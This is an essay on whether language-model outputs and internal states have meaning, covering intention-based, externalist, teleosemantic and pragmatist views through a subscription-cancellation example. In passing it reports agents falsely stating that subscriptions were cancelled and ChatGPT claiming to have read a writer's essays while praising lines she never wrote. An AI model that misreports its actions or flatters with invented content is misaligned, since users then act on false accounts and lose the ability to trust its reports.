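# Can We Act on What Language Models Say? Usefulness, Reliability and Meaning

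## The question and its background

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that learns to write text from vast amounts of existing text. LLMs run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and companies also use them to answer customers and carry out their requests. For example, an LLM that manages accounts for a streaming service has to treat "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" as the same request, and "pause my subscription" as a different one. Depending on the request, the model closes the account or freezes it for a while, and the monthly charge stops for good or resumes later.

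If this goes well day after day, the company and its customers come to rely on the model. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what that success shows. It may show only that the model is a dependable tool for the job, or it may also show that "cancel" in the model's replies means *cancel*, or that something inside the model is about cancelling. Metasemantics is the study of what makes a word or a state mean what it does, and the people who study it don't agree on the answer for human beings either.

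Cancelling a subscription is an everyday request. "Cancel Subscription" is one of the 27 standard customer requests in a public set of 26,872 question-answer pairs that *Do Large Language Models Need Intent?* (2025) describes. A prompt in *SAGE* (2026), a test for service agents, shows how a model's interpretation of a customer's words leads to action. The model, working for a telecoms company, must label each request Enquiry, Change or Cancel, and the label determines the next stage of the company's procedure. The prompt also lists the penalty fee for leaving a contract early. There is no label for "Pause", so the model would have to give a request to pause one of the three labels, and the wrong one could be a step towards charging the customer that fee.

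### From the customer's words to an action

The model cuts the message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) explains that the network then revises each vector, layer after layer, based on the tokens around it. The vector for "end" in "end my plan" can therefore become different from the vector for "end" in "the end of the month". Words that people use in similar contexts get vectors that lie close together. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) connects this with an old idea in linguistics, that the contexts in which a word appears are a guide to its meaning.

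Comparing vectors does not always reveal that two sentences mean the same thing, though. *LLM-Guided Lifecycle-Aware Clustering of Multi-Turn Customer Support Conversations* (Pattnayak, Chowdhuri and colleagues, 2026) used a small, older model that gives each whole sentence one vector. It compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two of them point the same way. "I want to cancel my subscription" and "Please stop my membership" scored 0.44, while two complaints about lost passwords scored 0.963. The filter treated sentences as duplicates only above 0.95, so it kept the two cancellations as separate requests. A chatbot does far more with its vectors than measure the angle between two of them.

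Developers train a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, the network works through trillions of words and learns to estimate how likely each possible next token is, given the tokens before it:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After each guess, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its parts affect one another, to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. The resulting model is good at continuing text but bad at serving customers. Given "I want to cancel my subscription", it might write the rest of a complaint letter instead of replying. In post-training, developers make the model usable for a company by training it further on sample conversations, then on people's rankings of its responses, and often on tasks where a program can check whether the answer was correct or the action worked. If a response froze the account of a customer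 who wanted to cancel, people would rank it low, and training would adjust the weights to make such responses less likely.

Some sceptics consider only pretraining and conclude that an LLM only predicts tokens. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy, because it mistakes a system's training objective for a full description of what the system does, and it ignores post-training. They are right that this is a fallacy, but showing that a model *could* be doing more than prediction does not show that it is.

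### What the model has to get right

The service needs its model to make a semantic distinction, which means that its responses differ when requests differ in meaning and stay the same when only the wording differs. A simple program can meet one of these conditions without the other. A program that closes the account whatever the customer writes treats "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" alike, but it also closes the accounts of customers who wanted a pause. A program that searches for the word "cancel" separates cancelling from pausing well enough, but it keeps charging a customer who writes "end my plan" and closes the account of anyone who writes "please don't cancel".

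Researchers can measure both whether a model's output stays stable under paraphrase and whether it shifts when the meaning changes. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) does so for models that match pictures with captions. If s(I, c) is the model's score for how well caption c fits image I, then the average of |s(I, c) − s(I, c′)| over paraphrases c′ should be close to zero. For a caption c† with the wrong object, colour or number, s(I, c) should be larger than s(I, c†) nearly every time, compared with half the time for random guessing. Ceron and colleagues (2024) built a comparable test from the statements in voting-advice questionnaires. According to *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026), some of their edits keep a statement's meaning and others reverse it.

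Whether a difference in meaning should change the response depends on the task. For example, "Cancel my subscription" and "cancel my subscription, I'm moving to Spain" differ in meaning, but the right response to both is to close the account.

A model must also act on the distinction between cancelling and pausing. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested this with the roles reversed, having 17 models act for the customer against a scripted platform that offered discounts and pauses to anyone trying to leave. Every request took the form "Please cancel my ...". When the user had given no instruction about such offers, 110 of 1,343 attempts ended in a pause and 58 in an accepted offer, nearly all from three models. Thirteen of the 17 models had no such outcomes. When the user had ruled out offers in advance, none of another 1,343 attempts ended in either. So the three models may well have represented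 the difference between cancelling and pausing somewhere in their processing, but they did not treat "cancel" on its own as refusing a pause.

### Three things that might have meaning

Suppose the service model replies, "Your subscription ends on 1 March." We can ask whether that *sentence* has content, meaning that it is about something and describes it in a way that could be true or false. We can ask the same about an *internal state*, such as a pattern of numbers that appears when a customer wants to leave and makes the model more likely to close the account. We can also ask whether the *system* means anything by what it writes, as a clerk would. Søgaard (2025) notes in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* that people use "having semantics" for all three: producing words with content, having internal states with content, and understanding words.

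Whether a chatbot's words have meaning and whether the chatbot itself means anything by them are separate questions. A railway timetable, for example, is about trains and can be wrong about them, though nobody thinks it has a mind. Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, argue that when the chatbot Claude produces "Madrid is the capital of Spain", the sentence has its ordinary meaning and is true. They leave open whether Claude itself means that Madrid is the capital of Spain. They call meaning "a low bar", which a sentence can clear with no mind or intention behind it. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that words depend for their meaning on a language that already exists. On this view, a model could fail every test for mental content and still produce meaningful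 text.

Content in a model's internal states does not imply that the model has a mind either. In a later post for the Brains Blog, also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some LLM states are about the world, but add that having such states does not entail having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. Much of the disagreement in this debate comes from people treating a claim about sentences or states as a claim about the system.

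### Three claims about usefulness

The practical claim is that the distinctions a model draws are reliable enough to act on in a given task, whatever is true about meaning. The evidential claim is that success in use is evidence that the model understands or has meaningful states. The grounding claim is that success in use is part of what makes the model's words or states meaningful.

Imagine that the manager of the streaming service reviews ten thousand conversations and finds the right action in all but a handful. She accepts the practical claim, though how few errors it requires depends on how serious a mistake would be. She can still reject the evidential claim, since customers repeat themselves and a long enough list of stock phrases might score almost as well without any understanding. Millière and Buckner argue that, in general, performance is only defeasible evidence of competence,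 because models sometimes rely on surface patterns that happen to correlate with the right answers. She can also reject the grounding claim, because "cancel" meant *cancel* before she bought the model and will still mean that if she replaces it.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, grant LLMs "unquestionable utility" and agree that people gain knowledge from them. But they argue that LLM outputs are meaningless, because meaning requires a speaker's intentions and LLMs have none. In their view, readers supply an ersatz meaning, much as a walker might read an English sentence into an ant's trail. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, similarly hold that LLMs circumvent the problem of connecting symbols to the world rather than solve it. In their formal model, getting from a prompt to a proposition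 requires a person to interpret the output.

One can also accept the evidential claim but reject the grounding claim. Smoke is evidence of fire but isn't part of what makes something a fire. Likewise, the model's success might be evidence of content that the model got elsewhere, such as from the people who wrote its training text.

The grounding claim needs more argument. A blog essay, *What Makes Semantics Semantic?*, illustrates it with an animal that meets two kinds of berry, one nutritious and one poisonous. If both kinds put the animal in the same internal state, it cannot tell them apart. If identical berries put it in different states at random, the difference between the states is noise. According to the essay, even a state that matches the kind of berry has meaning only once acting on it gets the animal better results and some process of selection preserves it. The grounding claim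 is narrower than the thesis of *usefulness grounds truth*, a post in the spirit of the American pragmatist William James that advises readers to forget about truth and ask what is useful. The grounding claim concerns what makes a sentence or state *mean* something, so it allows a meaningful sentence to be useful and false.

### The argument from usefulness

Put in steps, the case for the grounding claim runs as follows.

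1. People act on what LLMs write, and often succeed.
2. They succeed because the outputs vary with the relevant facts. When what the customer wants changes, so does what the model does.
3. Training, developers and users keep the states and systems that work in this way, and change or discard the ones that don't.
4. When a process keeps a state because it tracks something, that makes the state about the thing it tracks.

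So some of the states inside LLMs are about things in the world, partly because those states are useful. This does not yet establish anything about the model as a speaker, and it applies to the output sentences only if they get their meaning from the states that produce them.

Hardly anyone denies step 1. Stone and Stojnić quote the columnist Ezra Klein, who needed a camp for his children on two odd days. GPT-5 listed almost a dozen real camps, and he enrolled his children in one of them. The difficulty is counting the successes. Of Liu's obstructed attempts, 440 ended without a cancellation. In 184 of those, the agent stated in its final report that the subscription was cancelled, so the user would have counted the attempt as a success until the next bill arrived.

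People who think that LLMs respond to statistics and not to meaning object to Step 2. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose language, English*, has the syntax of English but very different meanings. They argue that, with everything else held fixed, a model trained on this community's text would end up with the same weights and outputs, so the model cannot be responding to meaning. This is a strong point about pretraining, but it is harder to hold everything else fixed once raters judge what the model does. People for whom "cancel" meant *pause* would mark the model down for closing their accounts.

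Step 3 is ambiguous about what is kept. Training keeps or alters particular internal states by adjusting the weights behind them, whereas a company that renews a contract keeps the whole system, perhaps because it is cheap. The reason a state is kept also matters. Research that Stone and Stojnić cite found that raters often prefer a response that agrees with a mistaken user to one that corrects them, and states kept for that reason track approval rather than the facts.

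Most of the philosophy is about step 4, the central idea of teleosemantics, the theory that a state's content depends on what selection shaped it to do. Those who tie meaning to intentions reject the step for words, because no record of usefulness amounts to an intention. Those who think LLMs inherit meaning from human speakers can accept the step but consider it unnecessary, because "cancel" already had its meaning in the training text. Success semantics, the theory that a belief's content is the condition under which actions based on it succeed, keeps the link with usefulness but does not need the history in step 3. Those who explain meaning through human practice doubt that internal states are the right place to look for it. *Denotation Without Answerability*, a newsletter essay, argues that a model's sentence can be true or false once people take it up and check it, whether or not the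 model is a speaker. On this account, a bare model lacks answerability, meaning that nothing holds it to what it has written or forces a correction.

In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, Cojocariu (2026) objects to step 4. He argues that teleosemantics gained its credibility by explaining creatures that evolution selected for feeding and fleeing, and that it loses its explanatory force when applied to systems that training selects for linguistic adequacy. This objection seems to apply to a model that has only learned to predict the next token of a complaint letter, but less so to one that developers have also rewarded for closing the right account.

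## Views on which usefulness does not decide meaning

Two groups of philosophers would reject the grounding claim even for a model that developers have rewarded for closing the right account. Sceptics hold that an LLM's words mean nothing, however useful they are to us. Their opponents think the words mean what they would mean in any English book, even if the model is useless. On both views, the streaming service's ten thousand good conversations have no bearing on what the model's words mean.

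### Symbols without a world

Someone trying to learn Chinese using only a dictionary written in Chinese could follow one definition to another without ever finding out which words are about horses. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. According to Koch's *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), critics who apply it to LLMs hold that a word refers to something only if perception, action or desire ties it to the world outside language. A model trained only on text seems to be in the same position as the dictionary reader, since its data show only which symbols occur together.

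In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a superintelligent octopus that eavesdrops on people who live on land until it can imitate perfectly how they use the word "coconut". They argue that the octopus still doesn't know what "coconut" means, because it has never been on land and so cannot connect sentences containing the word to coconuts. For the same reason, they say, an LLM cannot get meanings from statistics about word forms.

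The story is persuasive about what the octopus knows, but it is much less clear what follows about the octopus's words. Bender and Koller don't distinguish meaning from reference, the relation between a word and the thing it stands for, and Koch thinks the octopus is a poor test of reference. A railway timetable has meaning but understands nothing, so a system's lack of understanding doesn't show that its text is meaningless. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), connect the inference from lack of understanding to lack of meaning with Titus's work on understanding.

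### The argument from intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye offer an argument that doesn't depend on what the octopus has or hasn't seen. It has two premises:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions and related attitudes.
2. LLMs lack those intentions and attitudes.

It follows that what LLMs produce has no literal meaning.

The case for premise 1 begins with ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment, so they take her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said was false. If they are right, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though every hearer understood it the other way.

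Pronouns and adjectives raise the same difficulty. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and either could own them. If Malik is five years old and 130 cm tall, "Malik is quite tall" is true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but false if the speaker is comparing him with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think only the speaker's intention can determine which of these meanings is the right one.

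This would show only that an LLM's *ambiguous* sentences lack a definite meaning. To extend the conclusion to all its sentences, Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that a written word is just a shape, and infinitely many possible languages could assign it a meaning. English conventions assign it one, but something has to make a particular use of the shape a use of English, and of one variety of English. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in Britain, but in Canada it is about footwear. They argue that a speaker has to settle on one set of conventions and expect the audience to do the same.

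Speakers can have these intentions without reciting them to themselves. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and her intention consists in the fact that a thought containing the animal concept led her to speak. A child can have such implicit intentions without any concept of a convention.

The case for premise 2 is more uneven. When someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers something about the F train and reports it. An LLM calculates which tokens are likely to come next and picks one, partly at random, which is why it can give inconsistent answers to the same question. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that if a model has any beliefs, they are about which tokens go with which. They add that the same type of network can process protein sequences or brain scans, and that nothing in the network's vectors marks them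 as representing language.

They also claim that "bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about animals or sport. That is true only before the network revises its vectors in context. Stone and Stojnić describe how training separates the meanings of "racket". It pushes the vectors for different occurrences of the word in different directions, some to predict neighbours such as "tennis" and "serve", and others to predict "din" and "banging". They cite studies of BERT, an older language model, as evidence that models encode fine-grained word senses.

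Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still reply that any set of vectors, however well sorted, is open to infinitely many interpretations. But they need to explain why the same isn't true of whatever goes on in Sita's head. Their own account of implicit belief appeals to internal units that correspond to things and have properties that correlate systematically with the properties of those things. A model whose states sort the animals from the equipment might partly meet that description.

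Stone and Stojnić reject the conclusion but offer better support for premise 2. When developers train a model on people's ratings, particular texts are scored in particular dialogues, and nothing guarantees that the training will consistently favour texts that convey one proposition over texts that convey another. Many philosophers also think that to intend something is to commit oneself to an outcome and stop considering options that conflict with it, and it isn't clear that choosing a high-scoring text involves any such commitment. And a speaker with a communicative intention, as the philosopher Paul Grice understood it, aims to change a hearer's mind by getting the hearer to recognise that aim. The raters' preferences are an average over strangers and are little guide to the mind of the person in the conversation. Stone and Stojnić think that such intentions are harder to attribute to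 newer systems, which look things up or reason step by step.

### Why meaningless text could still be useful

One way to resist the argument is to say that a word gets its meaning from its role in reasoning, without any link to the outside world. On this theory, you mean *and* by "and" if you are disposed to follow two patterns:

- from A together with B, infer "A and B";
- from "A and B", infer A, and infer B.

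Hattiangadi and Schoubye grant that LLMs can follow these patterns, and they grant the theory too, at least for logical words. But an AND gate, a simple electronic component, has the same structure. Its output is 1 only when both of its inputs are 1, and the 1s may represent true statements, high voltages or bright lamps. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that "and" expresses the logical concept only if the words on either side of it express propositions, and they have already argued that nothing in an LLM's output does. The reply therefore gives no independent support to their main argument. Søgaard extends the role-based approach to all words, partly because the geometry of a model's vectors resembles that of physical and perceptual spaces. Hattiangadi and Schoubye dismiss this in a footnote as open to the same objections.

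Hattiangadi and Schoubye still have to explain how people learn things from strings that, on their view, are meaningless. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it produces "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly." They hold that there is no fact about whether "bat" here means the animal or the sports equipment. On their account, the reader treats the string as if a cooperative English speaker had written it, and chooses the interpretation from which she can expect to learn the most. The sentence would be obviously false if it were about sports equipment, so she reads it as being about the animal and ends up with a true belief. They accept that she has not learned this from testimony, that is, by being told it, and leave open what justifies her belief.

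This explains why the reader settles on the animal, but not why sentences read in this way so often turn out to be true. Charitable reading could not have made the camps on Ezra Klein's list exist. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that LLMs are sensitive to "non-semantic proxies", so they can reply that the statistics of text track the facts well enough for many purposes. But then the ant's trail is a poor comparison, because it gives no reliable information about what it seems to depict.

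### Borrowing a name

The opposing view starts from the observation that people can use a name to refer to something even when their beliefs about it are wrong. Philosophers once thought that a name refers to whatever fits the descriptions that speakers associate with it. Saul Kripke pointed out that someone can refer to Einstein while believing only that Einstein invented the atomic bomb, which is false. In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler (2025) describes a man who overhears a conversation about Botticelli, thinks Botticelli is a kind of pasta, and can still report truly that "they were talking about Botticelli".

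Kripke explains reference by a causal chain. Somebody gives a person a name, others pick it up and pass it on, and later speakers who use the name refer to that person. Hilary Putnam defended a similar view of words for kinds of things. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, because other people in the community can tell the two apart. Philosophers call such theories externalist because they make reference depend on facts outside the speaker's head.

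Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply externalism to LLMs, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye retell their main example. Lucy, who has never heard of Peano, reads on an unreliable webpage that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Her only belief about him is now false, because the proof was Gödel's. When she repeats the claim to her teacher, she still says something false *about Peano*. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that an LLM can borrow the name in the same way, because its training data consist of "forms with particular histories of meaningful use". This is a direct answer to the problem of the Chinese dictionary, because the people who compiled the dictionary knew what horses were. Likewise, the octopus picked up "coconut" from people who had seen coconuts.

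Kripke also requires that whoever picks up a name intend to use it with the same reference as before, which makes it harder to argue that LLMs can refer. If I hear "Napoleon" and decide to give the name to my pet aardvark, my use of it is no longer part of the chain that leads back to Napoleon. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the required intention must be very slight, perhaps just a general intention to belong to a linguistic community, and that they see no clear argument either way about whether LLMs could have it.

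Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a general intention would not settle which "bat" is meant. Lucy may defer to the webpage unconsciously, but her deference consists in having acquired a concept of Peano from it, and that concept explains her later uses of the name. In their view, LLMs have no such concepts, so the argument again depends on premise 2.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose dropping the intention and letting a name refer to the dominant source of the information the system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the dominant source, then a model that gives another Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. This is a good objection to any rule that assigns one bearer to each name, but particular uses of a name can have their own sources. Wheeler imagines sharing an email account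 with his son, who is also called Samuel. A bank's automated "Message for SAMUEL" still refers to one of them because of a form one of them filled in.

### What could replace the intention?

Koch assumes that LLMs have no mental states like ours and argues that they can refer anyway. Koch's later article, *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, explains the purpose of Kripke's condition. People are free to start a new practice with an old name, so something has to ensure that they continue the old practice, and an intention does this. LLMs have no such freedom. Developers build them to use words as they are used in the training texts, and this design ensures the continuity that an intention ensures in people.

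Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning* (2025), objects that models do not use words "in just the same way" as people, because models work with vectors, and one that cannot see cannot describe the beach ball in front of it as red. Koch replies that the claim was about which practice the model continues, not about the mechanism, and that the causal theory never required speakers to recognise the things they name. Koch has the stronger argument here, but Green is right that the argument from the causal theory has a limited scope. It covers names and words for kinds, but not words like "every" and "might", which nobody introduced by pointing at something.

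Green prefers to use J. L. Austin's idea of a phatic act, the act of uttering words in a way that is sensitive to their grammar. Green can say "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing what it means, and the Swahili words still mean that the dog barks. LLMs are sensitive to grammar, so on this account their words carry their ordinary meaning too. Koch answers that even a phatic act requires an intention, since a competent speaker who coughs and happens to make the sound "go" has not used the word. But grammar played no part in producing the cough, so Green's criterion excludes it without requiring an intention.

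Wheeler denies that LLMs belong to Kripke's chains. He says training uses people's posts as data, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in books of philosophy without caring what Kant meant. His evidence includes ChatGPT's description of its own workings, which is weak evidence, as he partly concedes. He also thinks that training leaves the model with an implicit semantics, which counting "and" would not produce. Wheeler thinks the meaning comes from the designers, who intended the system to produce true and relevant sentences. On this view, a thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F" states a truth for the same reason.

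Stone and Stojnić accept this explanation for form letters and station signs but not for chatbots, because no engineer decided what ChatGPT's "those pieces" should refer to in a given conversation. Lederman and Mahowald object instead that if two teams built the same model, one to measure the probability of sentences and the other as a chatbot, it would be odd for only the second team's model to produce meaningful text.

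In *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Jessica Pepp distinguishes a "subjectivist" source of meaning, the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces the words, from a "consumerist" source, the language itself. Human speech draws on both, while LLM text has only the consumerist kind, so its meaning looks like an illusion to people who recognise only the subjectivist kind. Her position is attractive because it preserves a real difference between a person's words and a chatbot's. But she still needs a reason to count the chatbot's output as English, rather than as marks that happen to look like English, such as sand blown by the wind into the shape of a sentence.

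### New sentences and new names

Lederman and Mahowald develop the idea that LLMs are cultural technologies, like libraries and photocopiers, which pass on what people have written but have no beliefs or intentions of their own. A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, even if the page blew into the machine by accident. But LLMs write sentences that nobody has written before, so copying alone cannot explain how their words refer to things.

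Consider a program that copies single words at random from a large collection of books. Each word inherits its meaning from the place it came from. If the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", Lederman and Mahowald judge that the sentence as a whole means nothing, because its word order is a fluke. What an LLM adds is sensitivity to *intelligibility*. A string is intelligible if somebody could understand it in line with the conventions of English. Their rough test for this sensitivity has two parts:

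- If the training text were intelligible, would the model reliably produce intelligible text?
- If the training text were gibberish, would the model produce gibberish?

LLMs pass both parts, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that new sentences can also inherit their meaning. A sentence doesn't have to be true to be meaningful, since "Shakespeare was born in 2023" is intelligible.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond with a dilemma. If understanding a string only means finding some possible language in which it makes sense, then intelligibility is easy to achieve and gives LLM text only the ersatz meaning of the ant's trail. If understanding means grasping what the producer had in mind, then LLM text is unintelligible, because the producer had nothing in mind. They add that a model trained on English*, whose words have different meanings, would be the same as one trained on English.

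A photocopier would also produce exactly the same marks in a community that spoke English*, yet Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that photocopies have meaning. They say this is because copying preserves the meaning of the original. That distinction is fair, but it means that the English* test alone cannot show that LLM text is meaningless.

Lederman and Mahowald then raise a problem for the view they have just defended. They asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, invent a new name for the person, and state some facts. It wrote about a "Marion Starlight", who helped to lead the French Revolution, joined the Committee of Public Safety, grew paranoid, and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is plausibly Robespierre, but no training text had called him Marion Starlight, so the name could not have inherited its reference. The description does not clearly single him out, since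 Saint-Just sat on the same committee and died on the same day. Their other example avoids this ambiguity. A model draws a new picture out of typed characters, names the parts, which did not exist until it drew them, and describes the picture using those names.

Lederman and Mahowald consider four places where human intentions might come in:

| Whose intentions? | Their objection |
|---|---|
| People who give feedback in post-training | Models without such feedback also produce apparently meaningful text |
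| The model's creators | The same model could have been built for another purpose |
| The user who writes the prompt | A random process could have generated the same prompt |
| The reader | If a frog's croak sounded like "rain" and came only before rain, the frog would be speaking English |

Lederman and Mahowald consider the reader the most promising of these. Otherwise, we have to deny that the new names refer, find a theory on which naming needs no intention, or accept that LLMs have intentions. They take the problem as some evidence that LLMs do have intentions, at least according to interpretationism. On that theory, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well, which means accurately, across many situations, and without too much effort. They stress that this has nothing to do with consciousness, and that many philosophers attribute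 beliefs to fish. Usefulness does have a role in interpretationism, because attributing beliefs to a model has to be useful to people who want to predict it, but the model's answers need not be useful to anyone.

Stone and Stojnić hold that naming needs no intention. In their example, a friend playing the same game has another revolutionary, Paul Barras, in mind but misremembers the history and describes Robespierre. They argue that the friend's text is about Robespierre, whatever the friend intended. Not everyone will agree, because Lucy's false belief did not stop her from talking about Peano, and the friend may likewise have named Barras and then got everything about him wrong.

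### Meaning as a low bar

Stone and Stojnić reduce the dispute to three claims that cannot all be true: chatbots produce meaningful text, text is meaningful only if communicative intentions lie behind it, and chatbots have no such intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the text is meaningful. Cappelen and Dever, in a more recent book, hold that chatbots do have intentions and treat ChatGPT as a full linguistic agent. Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning requires communicative intentions, for people as well as for chatbots.

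The best evidence for these views comes from slips of the tongue. Suppose someone means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." The speaker didn't intend to use the word "rats", but the sentence is still false rather than meaningless, and it would be marked wrong in a quiz. In another case, a doctor points at a hospital room, looks at a stopped watch and says, "She should receive her medication in two hours." The patients have swapped rooms. A nurse who gives the wrong woman the drug at the wrong time can rightly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions.

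On their account, an utterance counts as the word "rats" because of the process that selected it. Psychologists who study speech think that related words compete in a speaker's mental vocabulary, and that sometimes the wrong one is selected. The selected word belongs to a chain of use that goes back to its origin, and it carries its conventional meaning with it. The aardvark's "Napoleon" is therefore a new word with an old spelling. An LLM's states for the two kinds of "racket" play a comparable part in selecting its words. The model need not intend to follow any convention, just as a chess program makes real chess moves without intending to obey the rules.

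Stone and Stojnić can therefore agree that Sita spoke falsely about the bat. Her intention and the word she selected pointed to the same thing, so we can't tell from her case which of them mattered. In the slip of the tongue they point to different things, and we base our judgement on the selected word. This seriously weakens premise 1. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still say that the speaker who said "rats" did at least intend to speak English, and that one failed intention does not show that language could work without intentions.

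Context is harder for Stone and Stojnić to explain. Even "Your subscription ends on 1 March" depends on who "you" are and which year it is. They argue that linguistic rules, not intentions, determine what pronouns refer to. Their evidence includes the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." Readers find it faulty, even though "her" could obviously only mean Thatcher, because the parallel between the two clauses forces "her" to refer to Reagan. If plausibility or the speaker's intention determined the reference, the sentence should be fine. This result is striking for pronouns, but Stone and Stojnić need similar rules for "quite tall" and much else, and they rely on their earlier work for most of these.

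On this view, a chatbot's text can be meaningful and still be false or manipulative. In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published a conversation in which she had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT claimed to have read "every word" and praised lines that she had never written. Critics who call such quotations fabricated, or "hallucinations", assume that the text is about her essays and misdescribes them, so they already treat it as meaningful. Critics who accuse ChatGPT of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, do the same. Stone and Stojnić add that even true flattery could be manipulative, so making chatbots truthful would not be enough to make them good.

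A sceptic can keep the criticism by saying that the quotations were false *as Guinzburg read them*, and that she was entitled to complain about a product that led her to read them that way. But a sceptic who says the text has no meaning cannot also call it false without qualification.

### What each side must say about a useful answer

Suppose a customer asks the streaming service when her plan runs out. The model replies, "Your subscription ends on 1 March", and she successfully arranges a new one for 2 March. The customer treated the reply as English, formed a true belief, and acted on it. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, the reply was neither true nor false. They can readily accept the practical claim, but they need to explain why reading the output as English works so much better than reading it as English*. The obvious explanation is that the model learned from people who were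 using English to describe the world, and that its statistics preserve enough of what they described. Opponents of Hattiangadi and Schoubye will say that this is what they meant by inheritance.

For Koch, Pepp, and Stone and Stojnić, the reply is about the customer's subscription, and it is true if the subscription ends that day. If the model had written "1 April", the reply would have been just as meaningful but false, and the customer would have missed a month of television. Inherited meaning explains how the answer *could* be true, but not why the model gave it instead of the false one, because the words in both have the same history. The explanation has to come from something else, such as the account records the model can consult or what its training rewarded.

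## Meaning as what makes action succeed

Some philosophers try to explain meaning by what people do with their beliefs. A customer who believes that her plan ends on 1 March arranges a new one for 2 March, and this works only if the old plan ends on the 1st. Perhaps that condition is what makes it a belief about 1 March. If a model's states work in the same way, then usefulness is connected to meaning. The idea goes back to the American pragmatists, who made one claim about meaning and another about truth that are easy to confuse.

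### Peirce on meaning and James on truth

In 1878 the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce argued in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* that having a clear idea of a thing takes more than recognising it and defining its name, which was all the logic books of his day required. *Semiosis and the Proof of Pragmaticism* (2023) quotes his rule for going further, now known as the pragmatic maxim. The rule is to consider which effects we think the thing has that could matter in practice. Our conception of those effects "is the whole of our conception of the object". To call a stone hard, for example, is to expect that many other substances won't scratch it. Likewise, a customer who understands the difference between "paused" and "cancelled" expects charges to resume after a pause but not after a cancellation.

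Peirce took the true opinion to be the one that investigators would eventually agree on, so tying meaning to successful action does not make every useful belief true. A comforting mistake about a bank balance would not survive investigation, even if it did a lot of good in the meantime.

William James brought truth and usefulness closer together. In *Pragmatism* (James, 1907), he accepts that a true idea agrees with reality, and then explains agreement as an ability "to guide us prosperously through experience". In Lecture VI, he describes a starving man, lost in the woods, who finds what looks like a cow path. If the man thinks there is a house at the end of it and follows it, he saves his life. But his belief is useful only because the house is there, so its usefulness looks like a consequence of its truth, which is a weaker connection than James wanted.

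The blog post that advises readers to forget about truth applies James's view to LLMs. It recommends asking whether they can summarise an article or drive a car safely, instead of whether they are intelligent. This is sensible advice for anyone who only wants to assess the practical claim. But truth still matters, because a summary of a contract is seldom useful unless it is accurate. Falsehoods can also be useful. If a chatbot tells a student that her essay is due on Friday when it is due on Monday, she may write a better essay, but the answer is still wrong.

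Misak (2026), in *Reclaiming Pluralism from the Truth Pluralist*, defends a single pragmatist account of truth for every kind of belief and traces it to Peirce and the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. Ramsey also connected meaning with usefulness without claiming that whatever is useful is true.

### Ramsey's chicken and Whyte's principle

In his half of a symposium, *Facts and Propositions* (Ramsey and Moore, 1927), Ramsey describes a chicken that has had unpleasant experiences with a certain kind of caterpillar and no longer eats them. We might say that the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous. Ramsey suggests that what connects its behaviour with poison is that avoiding the caterpillars is useful if, and only if, they are poisonous. If they are harmless, the chicken is missing a meal. In general:

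*A state is a belief that p if the actions it leads to are useful when, and only when, p.*

Usefulness determines what the chicken's belief is about, and the belief is then true if the caterpillars are poisonous and false if they aren't. Ramsey didn't think truth needed further explanation, since saying it is true that Caesar was murdered adds nothing to saying that he was.

Ramsey offered this only for simple beliefs like the chicken's, and set it aside when he turned to beliefs people express in words. In 1990 J. T. Whyte extended it to all beliefs. His principle, the standard version of success semantics, is that a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the action the belief and a desire together cause will fulfil that desire. Nanay (2012) quotes and criticises the principle in *Success semantics*.

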